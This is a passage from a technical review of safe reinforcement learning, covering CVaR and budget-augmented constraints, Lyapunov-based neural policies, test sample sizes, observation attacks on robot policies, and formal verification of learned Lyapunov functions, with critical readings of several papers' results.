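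In the other task, the agent chose advertisements for a website's visitors in a simulator that Adobe had trained on real data. It picked one of four classes of advertisement at each of 15 steps and tried to maximise a user's discounted number of clicks. The constraint required a tail average of at least 0.12 clicks.

| Method | Average clicks | Tail average |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no limit | 0.40 | 0.04 |
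| Policy gradient, CVaR limit | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Actor-critic, no limit | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR limit | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Both constrained methods met the limit but lost 28% and 56% of their clicks, respectively. The tail figures fit an average over the worst 95% of users and can't be an average over the worst 5%. A user who never clicks scores 0, and one who clicks at all scores at least 0.7 after discounting. For the worst 5% to average more than 0, over 95% of users would have to click, which would put the overall average at about 0.7 or higher. The experiment suggests that the constraint spread clicks over more people, but it is weak evidence about rare bad outcomes.

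### Putting the remaining budget into the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aimed for a stricter limit that every episode must satisfy with probability one. Their method gives the policy an extra input z, which starts at the budget d and falls as the agent incurs costs:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

The experiments used γ = 1 for this calculation, so z was the remaining budget. Once z falls below zero, the agent receives a penalty of n at every step instead of its normal reward. Any standard algorithm can train on this modified task without a Lagrange multiplier.

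Like the accumulated cost that CVaR methods add to the state, z lets the robot take fewer risks once it has used most of its budget. When Sootla and colleagues removed z in a double-pendulum task, the policy left much of its budget unused and performed considerably worse.

The "almost surely safe" theorem applies when the penalty for exceeding the budget is infinite. Any positive probability of a violation would then make the expected penalty infinite, so an optimal policy with a finite expected penalty never exceeds the budget. This argument assumes that such a policy exists. The theorem doesn't apply if a pedestrian can step in front of the robot in a way that no policy could avoid, and this alone can use up the budget. It also assumes that training finds an exact optimum, which a neural network can't guarantee. It covers only the optimal policy, so the robot may exceed its budget many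 times while learning.

A program also has to use a finite n. Suppose a shortcut earns the robot 3 extra units of reward, but on one trip in 1,000 it exceeds the budget with 20 steps left. The expected penalty is 0.02n, so the best policy still takes the shortcut if n is below 150. Making n very large is not a reliable fix. On the double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues used n = 200 and found that values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more outliers, which they attributed to numerical problems.

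They also tested the method on a version of Safety Gym's Car Goal task, in which the car started at a random position and had to reach a goal near a fixed unsafe area. They set the budget to the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, which was 19.88 for the car. The table gives results from training data. The 90% quantile is the cost that 90% of episodes did not exceed.

| Method | Reward | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
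|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, ignores cost | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR-Lagrangian, worst 1% | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

With this budget, even the algorithm that ignored cost met the average limit. CPO and the Lagrangian methods also met it, but at least a tenth of their episodes had a cost more than twice the budget. PID-Lagrangian had the lowest average cost of the three but the highest 99% quantile.

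The CVaR method greatly reduced the number of costly episodes but missed its own target. Its 99% quantile was 39, so the worst 1% of its episodes averaged at least 39, about twice the budget. Sauté did best and earned only 5% less reward than unconstrained TRPO, but it wasn't safe with probability one. Its mean cost was 0.22, and at most 1% of its episodes had any cost. Those episodes must therefore have averaged about 22 or more, so some of them exceeded the budget.

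Sootla and colleagues fixed the position of the unsafe area because random layouts might have made the constraint impossible to satisfy. This favours their method, Sauté, because its theorem assumes the constraint can be satisfied. On the harder and more varied tasks that Tomilin and colleagues used, a Sauté version of PPO met even the average limit in only 6 of 24 settings.

### How large the violations are

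In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) counted the episodes whose cost exceeded the budget of 25 and, among them, the "catastrophes" whose cost exceeded four times the budget. In one task, a simulated car had to reach a goal while avoiding eight puddles and a moving box. They trained six policies with PPO-Lagrangian and tested each for 200 episodes. The cost exceeded 25 in 20.8% of episodes and 100 in 13.2%, so almost two thirds of the violations were catastrophes. The average cost was 36.1, so the policies also failed to meet the constraint they were trained on.

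The study mainly aimed to test whether a vision-language model could warn of collisions. The researchers used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, such as a racing car about to crash. Their method rewarded the agent for images that matched descriptions of desirable situations. The method made no detectable difference in the puddle task. In a driving task with dense traffic and a large map, the catastrophe rate fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. But it rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in an easier version with less traffic and a smaller map.

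Some of the improvement in dense traffic may come from cars that hardly drove. Of the episodes with the new method, 28.6% had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. Tetteh and Fleming also tested whether CLIP scores could warn of collisions on a separate racing track, but none of the scores rose beforehand. They drew the driving test scenarios from the training pool, so these results don't measure how the policies would handle new roads.

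The frequency and size of violations can also move in opposite directions. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose network weights stay fixed after training. An agent can adapt to an unfamiliar task because its network receives a record of its recent actions, rewards and costs. Their method, A-Lag, adds a Lagrange multiplier that rises after an episode exceeds its cost budget and makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely in the next episode. They compared it with Safe AD, the same kind of agent without a multiplier, on two simulated robots that had to discover a hidden speed limit.

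| Robot | Method | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Average excess in those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 3.70 | 12.3% | 20 |
| | A-Lag | 3.59 | 15.8% | 13 |
| Ant | Safe AD | 5.55 | 35.6% | 6 |
| | A-Lag | 4.08 | 18.4% | 12 |

On HalfCheetah, A-Lag had a slightly lower mean cost but broke its budget more often. On Ant, it broke the budget about half as often but by twice as much each time. Whether that is an improvement depends on the harm. Two brief touches of a flower bed may be preferable to one long drive through it, but a fragile vase may break at the first touch. A-Lag also gave up reward for its gains. It did not have both a lower violation rate and a higher final return than Safe AD in any of the five environments.

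### How many test episodes a claim needs

If a policy fails in a share p of episodes, the chance that n independent test episodes contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n. After 300 episodes without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1%. If failures occur, establishing the same bound takes more episodes. The table shows roughly how many episodes an engineer must plan for.

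| Claim at 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 5% | 60 | 95 | 125 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| Failure rate below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |

Sootla and colleagues described several of their pendulum policies as safe with probability one because every test trajectory stayed within the budget. They tested five policies per method for 100 trajectories each. Even if all 500 trajectories for a method are pooled, a failure rate of up to 0.6% remains possible.

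Comparing two methods takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 2%, a researcher needs about 2,300 episodes per method.

Testing many policies and keeping the best one also weakens the claim. Suppose ten policies each fail in 1% of episodes, and an engineer tests each one on 300 episodes. The chance that at least one passes without a failure is about 40%, although none is safer than the others. The engineer should choose a policy first and then test it on new episodes.

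### Why more episodes can't replace more seeds

A long test measures the failure rate of one trained policy. Testing whether a training method reliably produces safe policies requires training several, and the same arithmetic applies to training runs. If all five runs produce a safe policy, the method could still produce an unsafe one in up to 45% of runs.

In Tetteh and Fleming's dense-traffic task, the catastrophe rate of PPO-Lagrangian ranged from 14% to 60% across ten seeds. They therefore calculated uncertainty by resampling seeds, which gave a 95% interval of 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points for the new method's improvement. Treating all 500 episodes per method as independent would have given an interval of about 7 to 18 points, which is far too narrow. When they trained five more policies with the new method's settings, the catastrophe rate was 27.6%, compared with 19.4% in the first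 batch. This 8.2-point difference is about two thirds of the reported improvement.

Kwon and colleagues compared agents trained on data with many different budgets to agents trained on data with one fixed budget, and found that the direction of the effect can depend on the seed. For Safe AD on Ant, varied budgets changed the violation rate by +8.4, −13.5 and +30.0 percentage points in the three seeds. They tested each seed for 4,500 episodes on the same tasks, so chance in testing can hardly explain these differences. Three seeds are too few to say whether varied budgets help here.

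### Unfamiliar conditions

These sample sizes are sufficient only if the robot meets the same mixture of conditions in use as in the test. If it completes 3,000 clean trips in summer, the 0.1% bound doesn't apply to trips on ice.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) measured this problem in simulated diabetes care. An agent recommended insulin doses and meals to simulated patients who differed in traits it could not observe, such as insulin sensitivity. The researchers trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, including CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. Policies that met their constraints on the training patients frequently violated safety requirements on new ones. This happened across diabetes types, age groups and families of algorithms, so it is unlikely to be a flaw of one method.

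They then added a filter that predicts each patient's blood glucose and discourages recommendations that would take it out of the safe range. For CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, the filter increased the time patients spent in that range by 13–14%. It can adapt its predictions to a new patient, but its benefit depends on how accurate those predictions are.

A test can also show how quickly safety deteriorates as conditions change. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes tests in which a simulated four-legged robot faces uneven ground, pushes, and noise in its observations and actions, with disturbances occurring at different rates. An engineer can then compare the disturbance level at which the robot starts to fail with the level expected in use.

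### Attacks on what the agent observes

Random noise is milder than an attack, in which someone chooses the errors that do the most damage. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) explained why the best policy under a cost budget is especially vulnerable. If more reward is available only at a higher cost, and the policy may randomise between strategies, the best policy uses its whole budget on average, which leaves no margin for errors.

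Any policy that earns more reward than the best policy within the budget must exceed the budget. An attacker can therefore cause violations by changing the agent's observations so that it earns more reward. For example, the delivery robot might take the shortcut on half of its trips, with an average cost of 5 and an average reward of 8.5. If false sensor readings raise the share of shortcuts to 60%, the cost rises to 5.6 and the reward to 8.8, so an operator who monitors only reward would see an improvement.

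Liu and colleagues found that this attack and one that directly maximised cost were both highly effective in simulation. Attacks designed to reduce reward, the usual aim in earlier work, did not always cause violations.

They also proved an upper limit on the excess cost an attack can cause, which depends on how sharply the policy reacts to small changes in its observations. The limit is loose for long tasks. Suppose γ = 0.99, the cost is at most 1 per step, and an attack can shift at most 1% of the policy's probability to other actions in any state. The limit on the excess cost is then about 990, although no episode can have a discounted cost above 100. The limit falls to about 2 if the attack can shift no more than 0.01%.

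Training on deliberately corrupted observations made the agents better at satisfying their constraints under attack. The theorem behind this training concerns the strongest attack within a fixed range of errors, but the program searches for that attack with learned critics and gradient steps. This search can miss the strongest attack, so an agent that performs well against the attacks it finds may still violate its constraints under others.

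## Experiments with Lyapunov-constrained neural networks

The Lyapunov method replaces a cost budget for the whole episode with a test at each state, and its safety proof covers every policy during training. But the proof assumes exact values and a feasible starting policy. Experiments with neural networks usually have neither, so they show how well the method limits cost when those assumptions fail.

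### Three critics and a copied policy

In 2018, Chow and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks in two algorithms. Safe DQN extends the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action, and safe policy improvement extends policy iteration. Both store past steps and use random batches of them to train three critics, which estimate future reward, future cost and the number of steps left in the episode.

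The algorithms need the step critic because they spread the unused budget evenly over the episode. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 5, and at the depot the cost critic gives 2 and the step critic gives 30. The margin per step is then ε = (5 − 2)/30 = 0.1, and the Lyapunov value of an action is

$$\hat Q_L(s,a) = \hat Q_C(s,a) + \varepsilon\,\hat Q_T(s,a),$$

where Q̂_C is the cost critic's estimate and Q̂_T the step critic's. Errors in the step critic can therefore loosen the budget too. If it gives 20 at the depot for a trip that really takes 30 steps, the margin rises to 0.15. Even if everything else is exact, the tests then allow an average cost of up to 2 + 30 × 0.15 = 6.5.

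The algorithm solves the local linear programs only for the states in a batch, and the policy network learns to imitate the solutions through policy distillation. In all other states, the network extrapolates from the batch, and the algorithm does not check whether the resulting policy satisfies the Lyapunov constraint.

Safe policy improvement can also move only part of the way to the new action probabilities. The test is linear in these probabilities, so a mixture of two policies that pass it also passes. A smaller step slows improvement but limits the damage if the critics are wrong.

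### Learning on a grid

Chow and colleagues tested both algorithms on the 25-by-25 grid from their planning experiment, with obstacles on about 30% of the squares. This time the agent did not know the transition probabilities. The network received either the agent's position or a colour image of the whole map, and the budget was either 1 or 5 steps on obstacles. After each episode of 100 steps, the program made ten training updates with batches of 128 stored steps. It replaced the baseline policy every 50 episodes.

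The first baseline was a randomised policy, which made the task harder and meant that the feasibility proof did not apply. If a random policy spends 30 of its 100 steps on obstacles and the budget is 5, the margin is (5 − 30)/100 = −0.25. The new policy then has to lower the expected Lyapunov value by 0.25 compared with the baseline at every state, which may be impossible in some of them.

Both algorithms nevertheless learned policies with good rewards in all four settings, sometimes close to those of the unconstrained versions. Once an algorithm had found a safe policy, all its later policies were also safe. The exact method has the same property, so the networks' errors were apparently small enough here to preserve it. The Lagrangian versions often earned less and were more likely to exceed the budget during training, even though Chow and colleagues had searched extensively for a good multiplier.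 Versions that learned the multiplier did about as badly or worse.

Safe DQN can take a long time to become safe. Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, later ran it on similar grids with the same two budgets and kinds of input, and it reached a safe policy only at the end of training. The same happened on a 16-by-16 grid with eight moving obstacles, where the agent saw only a window of 5 by 8 squares and had a budget of 10. On a real pavement, the robot would keep hitting obstacles until it found a safe policy. These results are consistent with the earlier ones, because an algorithm that stays safe after finding a safe policy may still need most of its training to find one.

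Jeddi and colleagues tried to shorten it with two additions. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, gives the agent a memory of earlier steps. A group of smaller networks predicts the probability that a sequence of actions will violate the constraint, and the differences between their predictions serve as a measure of uncertainty. The agent then picks the actions with the lowest weighted sum of predicted risk and uncertainty. This system met the budget from the first episodes on the static grids and earned more reward than safe DQN.

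Jeddi and colleagues tested the additions only together, so the experiment does not show which one helped. The risk predictor can't explain safe behaviour in the very first episodes, because it has to learn from violations. The published weight on uncertainty is −2,000, which favours uncertain actions because the rule minimises the sum. Either the sign is a misprint or the term encourages exploration instead of caution.

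The Lagrangian methods did badly in this comparison, and TRPO-Lagrangian found no feasible policy at any obstacle density. In Safety Gym, the same method had the lowest constraint violation of all the constrained algorithms, so poor tuning may explain part of its failure on the grid.

### Correcting the parameters or the action

The linear programs work for a grid with four moves, but not for a robot that sets its own speed, because it has infinitely many possible actions. Chow, Nachum and colleagues developed two replacements in *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, which appeared at a robotics conference in 2020. An earlier version, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, appeared in 2019.

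The first replacement, parameter projection, corrects each update of the policy network. It subtracts a multiple of the cost gradient from the reward gradient, and a formula gives the smallest multiple that satisfies the averaged, linearised constraint. This version amounts to CPO without its line search. Unlike CPO, it also works with off-policy algorithms such as deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG).

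The second replacement, action projection, is the safety layer that changes each proposed action just enough to pass a linearised test. Let a_θ be the action that the network proposes and a_B the baseline's action in the same state. Let g be the gradient of expected future cost with respect to the action, measured at a_B. The layer outputs

$$a = a_\theta - \lambda\,g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{g^\top(a_\theta - a_B) - \varepsilon}{g^\top g}\right).$$

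In the delivery robot example, the baseline speed is 1 metre per second, the slope g is 0.2 and the margin ε is 0.1. If the network outputs 2 metres per second, the predicted increase is 0.2, which is 0.1 above the margin. The formula gives λ = 0.1/0.04 = 2.5, so the layer reduces the speed by 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, to 1.5 metres per second. An output of 1.2 metres per second passes unchanged.

The 2019 version printed this formula with a plus sign. A layer built from it would increase the robot's speed to 2.5 metres per second. The 2020 version has the correct sign and also mixes the proposal with the baseline's action before applying the correction. With a weight of 0.8 on the baseline, a proposal of 2 becomes 1.2. This slows the robot but keeps its action close to the one at which the linear approximation is accurate.

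If the baseline is over budget, the margin is negative and the layer slows the agent down. With ε = −0.1, it reduces the proposed speed from 2 metres per second to 0.5. But a cost critic that underestimates the baseline's cost can make the margin positive, and the layer then stops slowing the agent.

Kushwaha and Biron point out that projections can also distort the policy gradient and slow learning. In the example, the layer turns every proposal above 1.5 metres per second into exactly 1.5. Changing the proposal from 2 to 3 doesn't change what the robot does, so a gradient calculated through the layer is zero.

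Neither projection corrects errors in the critic, so Chow and colleagues suggest taking a recovery step like CPO's when a policy exceeds its budget, and setting a stricter budget in the algorithm than the real one.

### Four simulated movement tasks

Chow and colleagues combined both projections with DDPG and with PPO, which uses only data from the current policy. They compared the resulting algorithms with unconstrained and Lagrangian versions of DDPG and PPO on four tasks, using ten seeds each.

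| Task | What has a cost of 1 | Steps per episode | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah: run on two legs | Each step at a speed above 1 | 200 | 50 |
| Point Circle: run in a wide circle | Each step outside a strip | 65 | 7 |
| Point Gather: collect apples | Each bomb | 15 | 4 with DDPG, 2 with PPO |
| Ant Gather: the same on four legs | Each bomb | Up to 500 | 10 with DDPG, 5 with PPO |

The Lyapunov methods quickly brought their cost below the budget and kept it there, while the Lagrangian method's cost tended to fluctuate around the budget. In three of the four tasks, the Lagrangian version of PPO exceeded its budget during training and the Lyapunov versions did not. With DDPG, the Lagrangian version earned much less reward in those three tasks than at least one of the Lyapunov versions. In the fourth task, Point Circle, the methods did about equally well with PPO, while with DDPG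 the Lagrangian version earned much more reward but broke the constraint more often.

Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and had fewer violations. DDPG usually learned faster than PPO but controlled cost less well, which Chow and colleagues attribute to its use of data from older policies. In the two Gather tasks, DDPG also had twice PPO's budget.

These results favour the Lyapunov methods, but some of the tests were easy. Ant Gather has eight bombs, so unless collected bombs reappear, no policy can exceed DDPG's budget of 10. Both Gather tasks also subtract at least as much reward for each bomb as they give for an apple, so even an unconstrained agent has a reason to avoid bombs.

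The comparison with CPO is also incomplete. Chow and colleagues used parameter projection with PPO in place of CPO, partly to avoid the computation the line search requires. But CPO relies on the line search to catch errors in its linear approximation, so the experiment doesn't show how the original CPO would have performed.

Chow and colleagues also searched widely over settings for every algorithm, such as learning rates, batch sizes and whether to use the cost-only safeguard step. They reported the best setting for each, judged by return and constraint satisfaction. This is fair to the competing algorithms, but an engineer who ran the same search on a physical robot would also incur the constraint violations of every rejected setting.

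### A navigation task that no method solved within the limit

The fifth task was closer to the delivery robot's. A simulated wheeled robot had to reach a goal 5 to 10 metres away in an office building, without a map and usually without seeing the goal. It received 64 noisy distance readings covering 220 degrees out to 5 metres, the goal's relative position, and how fast that position was changing. Five times a second, it chose a forward speed and a turning speed. An episode lasted up to 100 steps, or 20 seconds.

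The robot accumulated cost whenever an obstacle was within contact distance, in proportion to its speed relative to the goal. Chow and colleagues limited the total cost over the whole trip because this lets the robot brush lightly against a wall but not ram it. They describe the total as impact energy, though energy grows with the square of speed. When a 150-kilogram robot speeds up from 1 to 2 metres per second, its kinetic energy rises from about 75 joules to 300, while the cost only doubles.

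Each method was trained 50 times and tested on 100 episodes with random starts. An episode counted as a success if the robot reached the goal before its cost exceeded the limit of 100. The Lyapunov methods succeeded more often than the Lagrangian method, whose robot tended to zigzag and collide more. They also succeeded more often than unconstrained DDPG, which got closer to the goal but exceeded the limit more often.

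None of the methods, including the two Lyapunov methods, met the constraint on average. The 2019 version reports that "all the algorithms converged pre-maturely with constraints above the threshold". Successful trips had costs of at most 100, so the remaining trips must have averaged more than 100. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the Lyapunov methods balance reward and cost better than their competitors, but contradicts the stronger claim that they keep a neural policy within its constraint.

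Chow and colleagues blame function approximation error and the task's randomness, and suggest that the limit of 100 was too strict. Randomness can contribute by making the critics harder to train, but it can't be the only cause, because the exact theorem covers random environments. Errors in the critics are a plausible cause, but the paper doesn't compare the critics' estimates with the true costs.

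A strict limit would be an explanation only if no policy could meet it, or if training could not find one that did. If no policy could meet it, there was no feasible baseline and the proof never applied. Training a policy only to minimise cost, or running a second experiment with a higher limit, would have helped to settle this, but neither version reports such a test.

It is also unclear how strict a limit of 100 is. Both versions divide the speed at each step by 100, the number of steps. To reach a total of 100, the robot would have to touch obstacles for the whole trip while the goal's relative position changed by 100 units per second. The real robot's top speed is about 2 metres per second, so the limit and the published formula can't be in the same units.

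The 2020 version keeps this result but makes weaker claims about the method. In the conclusion, "achieve safe learning" became "enforce near-safe learning", and the abstract now describes near-safe policies instead of safe ones. A new paragraph states that these algorithms, like CPO, have "no provable safety guarantee" because they don't account for function approximation error. These changes bring the claims closer to the evidence, although even "near-safe" overstates the navigation result if the costs were far above the limit.

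Chow and colleagues also tested the trained policies in a different, larger building (60 by 47 metres instead of 22 by 18), with goals up to 15 metres away. All methods succeeded less often as the distance grew, but the Lyapunov methods still had higher success rates and lower costs than the others. This is evidence of their relative robustness, which matters because Kushwaha and Biron warn that learned Lyapunov functions may hold only on data like those seen in training.

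### Five hundred metres in an office

Finally, Chow and colleagues ran the policy with action projection on a real Fetch robot, which weighs 150 kilograms and can reach 7 kilometres per hour. It completed 12 tasks five times each in an ordinary office, travelling 500 metres in total through narrow corridors and around people. They report that it robustly avoided fixed obstacles and people. When it found no clear path, it sometimes stopped instead of squeezing past, which they say is the behaviour they wanted.

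The trial shows that a policy trained entirely in simulation can steer a heavy robot through a real office using noisy distance readings. It also revealed a wobble that had not appeared in simulation, probably caused by the wheels slipping on the floor. A short trial works well for finding such problems, because an effect that occurs on most trips will appear within the first few.

Sixty runs are too few to rule out rare failures. A robot that hits something once per kilometre on average would complete 500 metres without a collision about 61% of the time. Even if all 60 runs were free of collisions, the true rate could be as high as 5% of runs, at 95% confidence. This calculation assumes that the runs were independent, but they repeated the same 12 tasks. If every repetition of a task had the same outcome, the trial would amount to only 12 runs, and the upper limit would be 22%.

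Chow and colleagues report no collision count or measured cost for the real robot, so the trial can't show whether the robot met any budget. It also can't show that the safety layer caused the careful driving, because no other policy drove the same routes. Kim and Oh's trial with a Jackal robot had only 10 runs per method, but it also tested CPO, so it provides some evidence about which method is safer on a real robot.

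## Formal verification of learned Lyapunov functions

A proof about a training algorithm can fail if the critic is inaccurate or a batch is unrepresentative. Formal verification instead checks the networks that training produces. Engineers train one network to control the system and another to serve as its Lyapunov function, then use software to prove that the Lyapunov function decreases at every state in a region. Because the proof is about the trained networks, it holds however noisy the training was.

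The software usually proves stability, not compliance with a cost budget. It certifies a region of attraction. If the system starts in this region, it never leaves and always returns to its target. For the delivery robot, a certificate could show that the robot reaches its charging dock without leaving a marked strip of pavement, but it would not limit how long the robot spends in a flower bed inside the strip.

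### Training on counterexamples

Let x be the state, measured from the target, and let f(x) be the speed and direction in which the state changes under the controller. The Lyapunov network V then changes at the rate V̇(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x). The networks must satisfy

$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \dot V(x) < 0 \quad \text{for every other } x \text{ in the region.}$$

For a system that moves in discrete steps, the last condition says that V is lower after each step than before it.

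Proving these conditions throughout a box certifies only the set of states where V is at most c, with c small enough that the whole set fits inside the box. A trajectory that starts elsewhere in the box can leave it while V is falling, and the proof does not cover states outside the box.

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, introduced the joint training of a controller and a neural Lyapunov function for systems with known equations of motion. A learner adjusts both functions, and a falsifier looks for counterexamples, which are states that violate the conditions. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, use a version of this loop with four steps:

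1. Sample states from the region and train both networks to reduce the average violation.
2. Hold the networks fixed and search for counterexamples with a fast method, such as following the gradient from many starting states towards larger violations.
3. Add the counterexamples to the training data and train again, until the fast search finds none.
4. Run a verifier. If it reports a possible violation, add nearby counterexamples to the data and return to training. If it proves that no violation exists, stop.

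The training loss averages two penalties over the sampled states:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\varepsilon\|x\|^2 - V(x)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\dot V(x) + \varepsilon\|x\|^2\big).$$

ReLU(y) is y if y is positive and 0 otherwise, so a state that satisfies both conditions with a margin of ε‖x‖² adds nothing to the loss.

An error in a condition that nobody checks can still void a stability guarantee. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports such an error in the published code of *Neural Lyapunov Control*. In one task, a vehicle follows a circular path, so it must keep steering even when it is exactly on course. The code forces the controller's output to zero there, so the vehicle drives straight on. The system therefore cannot remain at the target, and the stability guarantee for that task is void. Li and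 colleagues also tested the networks published with a 2024 method by Wang and Fazlyab, and none held its system at the target. Newer designs avoid the problem by subtracting the network's output at the target and adding the correct value.

### A gap between the samples

A one-dimensional example shows why step 4 is necessary. The delivery robot drives straight towards its dock, and a separate controller takes over for the last metre. Let x be the distance to the dock in metres, and let V(x) = x. The region to verify runs from 1 to 4 metres. Suppose that under the trained network the distance changes at a rate of

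$$\dot x = -0.2 + 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2.02) - 20\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2.05) + 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2.08)$$

metres per second. An engineer tests a point every 10 centimetres. At all 31 points the ReLU terms add up to zero, so the robot approaches at 0.2 metres per second and V falls.

Between 2.02 and 2.08 metres, however, the ReLU terms form a spike that peaks at 0.3 at 2.05 metres. A robot at the peak moves away from the dock at 0.1 metres per second. A robot that starts at 4 metres slows down in this interval, stops at 2.06 metres and never reaches the dock.

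A gradient search can also miss this violation. The rate is constant outside the spike, so its gradient there is zero and the search stays where it started. It finds the violation only if it starts inside the spike, which covers 2% of the region. With 100 random starting points, it has a 13% chance of missing it. In a system with six variables, a violation that covered 2% of each variable's range would occupy about 6 parts in 100 billion of the region, and a million random starts would almost certainly miss it. A gradient search can therefore prove that a certificate is wrong by finding a counterexample, but it can't prove that the certificate is valid.

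### How a verifier covers every state

Berkenkamp and colleagues covered the states between grid points by using limits on how quickly the functions can change. Newer verifiers instead calculate bounds that hold for every state in a box.

dReal is a widely used example of an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a program that decides whether a logical formula about numbers has a solution. The engineer enters the opposite of the desired property, for example that V̇ is zero or positive somewhere in the region. dReal replaces each variable with an interval and calculates a range that must contain every possible result. If the whole range is negative, V falls everywhere in that box. Otherwise dReal cuts the box into smaller ones and tries again. If it eliminates every box, the formula has no solution and the property holds throughout the region.

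In the robot example, all three ReLU terms are zero from 1 to 2 metres, so a single calculation verifies the whole interval. From 3 to 4 metres the true rate is also −0.2, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of +19.8. The bound combines the largest value of one term with the smallest value of another, even though no single x produces both. Beyond the spike, the bound becomes negative only for pieces shorter than 1 centimetre. This example would need about 300 such pieces, but as with a grid of points, each added variable multiplies the number.

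Bound propagation reduces this problem by passing upper and lower bounds through the network, layer by layer, as straight-line functions of x instead of plain intervals. Between 3 and 4 metres every ReLU term is a straight line, so the three cancel and the bound is exactly −0.2. Where a ReLU switches on inside a box, straight lines can only enclose it approximately. The verifier then splits the box and bounds each part separately, a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with branch and bound.

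Mixed-integer programming represents each ReLU exactly, using a variable that is 0 when the ReLU is off and 1 when it is on. An optimiser then searches for the largest possible change in V. For the robot, it would find the maximum of 0.1 at 2.05 metres. Twenty ReLUs that can each be on or off give about a million combinations, but the optimiser can usually rule out most of them in groups. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* to verify the conditions without approximation for systems whose dynamics were also a neural network. Other equations of motion, such as those with a sine, first need straight-line bounds. Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023) combined such bounds with a gradient search that speeds up training in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*.

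If a verifier that relies on bounds finds no violation, the result is a proof, but a violation it reports may be a false alarm caused by loose bounds. dReal stops splitting a box once it is narrower than a chosen tolerance and returns it as a possible violation. Hu and colleagues therefore sample states around that box and add only those that actually violate the conditions to the training data.

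### From two variables to twelve

Li and colleagues tested how far this approach extends. Their training method uses a theorem by the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov, which describes a Lyapunov function W that marks the true edge of the region of attraction. One such function is

$$W(x) = \tanh\Big(a\int_0^\infty \|x(t)\|^p\,dt\Big),$$

where x(t) is the trajectory that starts at x, and a and p are positive constants. If the system approaches its target quickly enough, the integral is finite and W is below 1. If the system never arrives, the integral is infinite and W equals 1. For the robot with the spike, W would be 1 for every start at 2.04 metres or beyond.

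The method uses the current estimate of W to choose training states. It takes some from inside the estimated region and others from where W is close to 1, so that the networks learn both to keep the region valid and to enlarge it. Random sampling works badly with many variables. For a cart that balances a pole, the final region occupied less than 1% of the training box. The box also grows during training to include successful trajectories. A second stage removes counterexamples.

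Their proof leaves out a small set around the target, where the trained V is not exactly zero. They verify that V decreases wherever it lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂, and that trajectories can't leave through the edge of the box. Every trajectory that starts with V at most c₂ then reaches the inner set, where V is at most c₁, and stays there. In the fully verified systems, the inner set took up less than 0.1% of the region. When the verifier finds a violation near one of the two levels, it moves that level and continues instead of starting again.

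The table shows the average volume of the region over five training runs, along with example verification times. Volumes for different systems are not comparable.

| System | Variables | Strongest check of the region | Volume | α,β-CROWN | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | Proof | 2,947 | 4 seconds | 25 minutes |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | Proof | 58 | 4 seconds | 11 hours |
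| Cart and pole | 4 | Proof | 306 | 21 hours | No result |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | Gradient search | 6.6 million | 58 hours, for an inner set only | – |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | Simulated trajectories | 1.2 billion | – | – |

For the cart and pole, the region was about 330 times as large as in the best earlier result. But going from two variables to four increased the verification time roughly 20,000-fold. Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the many multiplications in V̇, which straight-line bounds enclose poorly.

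For the six-variable quadrotor, the proof covers only a thin shell around an inner set. In this shell, V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001 and decreases over time, so the quadrotor can't cross it outwards and never leaves the inner set. The proof does not show that the quadrotor reaches its target, but staying inside may be more useful for safety, provided the set contains no dangerous states.

With twelve variables, longer gradient searches still found counterexamples after extensive training, even though more than a million simulated trajectories all converged. If the starting states are independent random samples, the failure rate is below about 3 in a million, at 95% confidence. A certificate can be false despite a high success rate, because a trajectory can reach its target even if V briefly rises on the way.

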